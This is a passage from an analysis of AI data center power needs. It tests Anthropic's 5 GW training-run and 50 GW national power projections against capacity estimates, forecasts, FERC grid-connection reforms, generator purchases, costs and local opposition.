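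Google is better placed to train one model with 5 GW. Its 20 sites in Epoch AI's September data should have about 5.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2027, or 6.6 GW of facility power. It designs its own chips and has trained models across multiple data centers. Still, it would have to take three quarters of that facility power away from its other products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

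### How much of the capacity one run gets

Developers don't normally use all their chips for one training run. Anthropic, for example, uses more than a million Trainium2 chips both to train Claude and to serve it to customers. An equal split of 5.6 GW between training, experiments and inference would leave about 1.9 GW for training. That is close to the July figure of 2 GW, but spread across eight sites instead of one.

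If the training run had to draw 5 GW on average, it would need 6.3 to 8.3 GW of capacity, since Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

The growth of computation suggests that the largest training runs will soon need more than one site. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that in two years the largest run could use chips equivalent to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million and should reach 1.8 million in early 2027. With the same mix of chips, 2.5 million would need about 3 GW of facility power, and newer chips would need less. That 3 GW is more than Anthropic projected in July but well short of the 5 GW it projected in March.

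The next evidence may come from Anthropic's own training run, which its chief executive has postponed to January 2027. The company does not appear to have announced the run's size. New Carlisle alone could supply about 1.2 GW of facility power for it, and all four Amazon sites together could supply 2 GW if Anthropic stopped using them for other work.

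## The call for 50 gigawatts of US power for AI

In March 2025 Anthropic asked for 50 GW of additional power by 2027. By July it was using the same figure for the total power the US AI sector would need by 2028. The federal government adopted much of what Anthropic wanted on permits but doesn't appear to have adopted the 50 GW figure. By a rough estimate, US AI data centers had 22 to 43 GW of facility power in early December 2026, up from 5 to 8 GW at the start of 2025.

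### How Anthropic reached 50 GW

Anthropic's July paper supports the figure in two ways. One is to multiply 5 GW by four or five developers and at least double the result to allow for inference, which gives 40 to 50 GW or more. This calculation leaves out the experiments that developers run before they train a final model. With the equal split between training, experiments and inference that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the total would be 60 to 75 GW. The total is proportional to the 5 GW estimate, so if each developer's largest run took 2 GW, Anthropic's method would give only 16 to 20 GW.

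The other way relies on outside forecasts for 2028 from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the research organization RAND and the government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Each forecast is for a different quantity.

| Forecast | Figure for 2028 | What it counts | Comparable US figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 56 GW | AI computing hardware in the US, without cooling | 67–84 GW of facility power |
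| RAND | 117 GW | AI worldwide | About 53 GW, if the US has 45 percent |
| Berkeley Lab | 74–132 GW | All US data centers | Most of the total, according to Anthropic |

By these forecasts, "at least 50 GW" was cautious for 2028. The 2027 date Anthropic gave in March is harder to defend. RAND also projected 68 GW worldwide for 2027, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). About half of that would be in the United States, giving the country a total of about 34 GW, while Anthropic wanted 50 GW of new power alone. The August 2025 white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI was even more conservative, with most of its scenarios reaching 50 to 70 GW in the United States only in 2030.

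### Power plants, grid connections and data centers

A gigawatt of new data centers can sometimes run with less than a gigawatt of new power plants. The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity, and utilities need all of it only in the few hours when demand peaks. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, with all the cuts made at peak times. But 50 GW of solar panels could not keep 50 GW of data centers running around the clock, because the panels produce no power at night.

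A data center also needs a grid connection, unless it has its own generators. The slowest work is often outside the data center. Anthropic allowed two years for building a data center, but a new power plant typically waits four to six years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line has taken more than ten years on average.

Anthropic's March target seems to refer to power plant capacity, while its July figure is closer to data center load. As a target for power plants, 50 GW was very ambitious. The US added roughly 40 GW of generating capacity for all customers in 2024, not counting storage. Gas plants can run at any hour, but Power Magazine reports that the US has recently added only 5.7 GW of them a year, and that EPRI expects 6.6 to 13.7 GW a year through 2030.

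### What Anthropic asked for, and what the government did

In March, Anthropic asked for faster permits with enforced deadlines, quicker approval of transmission lines, and federal land where developers could put data centers next to power plants. It also asked the federal government to work with states on their permits and to consider spending existing funds on energy projects.

Under the plan in the July paper, a developer building on federal land would need a federal environmental review instead of state and local zoning approval, and agencies could do part of that review before anyone had picked a site. The Energy Department could approve some power lines in place of state regulators. Utilities would have to connect new power plants in two to three years. As a last resort, the president could order connections under the Defense Production Act, which gives defense needs priority in the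 civilian economy.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* that same month. The plan has more than 90 policy actions, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025), and infrastructure is one of its three main parts. President Trump also signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers and open federal land to them. Anthropic welcomed the plan's commitments on permits and wrote that many of its recommendations reflected the March letter, but did not mention the 50 GW target. The plan appears to set no target in gigawatts, and the permitting order only sets a threshold for individual projects, covering data centers that need more than 100 MW. Trump had set a national goal of 300 GW of new nuclear capacity by 2050, but that goal is not specific to AI.

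Grid connections have taken longer. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW. In June 2026 FERC declined to write a national rule and told regional grid operators to draft their own, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*. The orders cover six regions and leave out utilities elsewhere, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*.

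Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators* reported that the operators must accommodate large users that either locate beside a power plant or accept power cuts when demand peaks. In July 2025, Anthropic had similarly suggested faster connections for customers who agree to such cuts. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed to curtail large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. But FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

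The major grid operators filed their new proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review. That would be much shorter than the waits Anthropic described, although any grid upgrades would be built after the review. Even if FERC approves the proposals quickly, they will come too late to help much with a 2027 target.

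### How much AI capacity the United States has

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI put current US AI capacity at 5 GW. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025. Most of the gap between the two figures can be explained.

The 5 GW was an assumption, half of a worldwide total of about 10 GW. That total came from data for 2024 and the start of 2025, so it was already out of date by August. At the growth rates that EPRI and Ostrovsky give, 64 to 100 percent a year, 10 GW would have grown to 16 to 20 GW by the end of 2025.

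Epoch AI's later estimate also includes more chips and more overhead. It assumes that all the AI chips sold by five large manufacturers run at full rated power, then multiplies by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling. One of the calculations behind the 10 GW covered only Nvidia's and Google's chips and allowed about 2.1 times their rated power. The higher multiplier alone would raise a figure of 16–20 GW to about 19–23 GW. The additional manufacturers and faster sales could account for the rest of the gap to 30 GW. Some of the chips sold by December may also not yet have been installed in a data center, in which case 30 GW is too high for what was running.

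For late November 2026, Epoch AI gives 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power at the 99 sites it tracks. A few of these sites are outside the US, including two in Malaysia, and many US sites are not included. Epoch AI puts the tracked sites' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 46 percent. If their share of AI power is the same, the worldwide total is about 44 GW. Another way to estimate the total is to add 11 months of growth to the 30 GW.

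The US share is uncertain too. EPRI assumed half, but cites a finding by Pilz and colleagues that the United States had 75 percent of the computing performance in their data on AI supercomputers.

| Method | Worldwide, early December 2026 | US, at half | US, at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked sites, scaled up | 44 GW | 22 GW | 33 GW |
| Chips sold, 64% yearly growth | 47 GW | 24 GW | 35 GW |
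| Chips sold, doubling yearly | 57 GW | 28 GW | 43 GW |

These totals may be too high. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, puts US data centers of all kinds at 53.7 GW, including 12 GW added in 2025. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25 percent of data centers' electricity use. That share of ADNOC's total would be 8 to 13 GW, compared with 15 to 22 GW for half to three quarters of Epoch AI's 30 GW. However, EPRI's share may not yet reflect the construction boom, and ADNOC's figure comes from a conference report, which is not strong evidence.

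If the table is right, the United States has added 17 to 35 GW of AI data center capacity since the start of 2025, or 34 to 70 percent of the 50 GW that Anthropic wanted. At 64 percent yearly growth, the total would be 38 to 73 GW by the end of 2027. "At least 50 GW by 2028" is therefore plausible, even though nobody is close to a 5 GW training run. Anthropic derived the 50 GW figure from the size of the training run, but capacity can grow without a run that large, as companies build more data centers for inference and experiments.

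### Demand, money and time

Critics of large power forecasts argue that much of the demand will never appear. A developer may ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, and if each utility counts the request, the same data center is counted several times. EPRI advises against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand, since new data centers take years to fill up and usually peak well below their stated maximum. In EPRI's low scenario, developers finish most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning by 2030, and data centers use about 380 terawatt-hours a year. In its high scenario, developers finish all the projects in both groups and 30 percent of those in early planning, and data centers use about 790 terawatt-hours a year.

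Double counting is much less of a problem for data centers under construction than for proposed ones. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, estimates that US data centers under construction at the end of September 2025 totaled 15.9 GW of IT power, though not all of them are for AI. The International Energy Agency, which also uses satellite tracking, found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of data centers designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. The agency still expects some planned projects to fail.

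Anthropic presented power as the main obstacle. Ostrovsky agrees that grid connections have been a bottleneck, but expects supply to keep up because energy costs so little compared with chips that anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

Anthropic's own purchases suggest the same. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) summarized in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. At that price, $2 billion per gigawatt, generators for 50 GW would cost $100 billion. The data centers and their chips would cost $1.4 to 1.6 trillion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Finance may therefore be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on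 track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To keep spending at that rate, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

But a company can't always get power quickly, even when it can easily pay for it. The supplier, OnePWR, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and lacked the money to complete the purchase. Anthropic took over the orders and, with them, OnePWR's place in the queue.

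### Who pays, and who objects

New power lines and plants cost money even if the data center they were built for never opens. The Energy Department proposed in 2025 that large users pay 100 percent of the cost of the grid upgrades they cause, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC's June orders are meant to keep those costs off other wholesale customers, such as utilities, but leave it to the states to protect households. In October the department asked for a way to track whether projects are delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the customers responsible would pay, as Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

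The evidence on household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centers, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. More electricity sales can spread a grid's fixed costs over more customers. But in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices in early 2026 were 76 percent higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some observers instead blame PJM's forecasts, and if they are right, customers are already paying for demand that may never come.

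Residents also object to the sites themselves. Near Colossus 1 in Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked after xAI installed gas turbines. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) describes growing local opposition, power shortages and supply problems, but it also counted 84 new proposals worldwide for data centers of more than 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's idea of building on federal land would avoid much of this conflict by removing the zoning process, but neighbors would lose the stage at which they can most easily object.

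### Anthropic's own stake

Anthropic has an interest in a high forecast, which is a reason to check the forecast against other evidence but not to assume bad faith. The company's spending suggests that it believes at least the part about its own needs. It has announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York, according to MediaPost's *Tech Companies Pledge Billions For U.S. Data Centers*, and it would be unlikely to buy 1.7 GW of generators if it were exaggerating its needs to win favors. However, the Financial Times had the size of the generator deal from a single person, and both companies declined to comment. The purchase also isn't evidence of what other developers need, and 1.7 GW is only about 3 percent of the 50 GW Anthropic called for.
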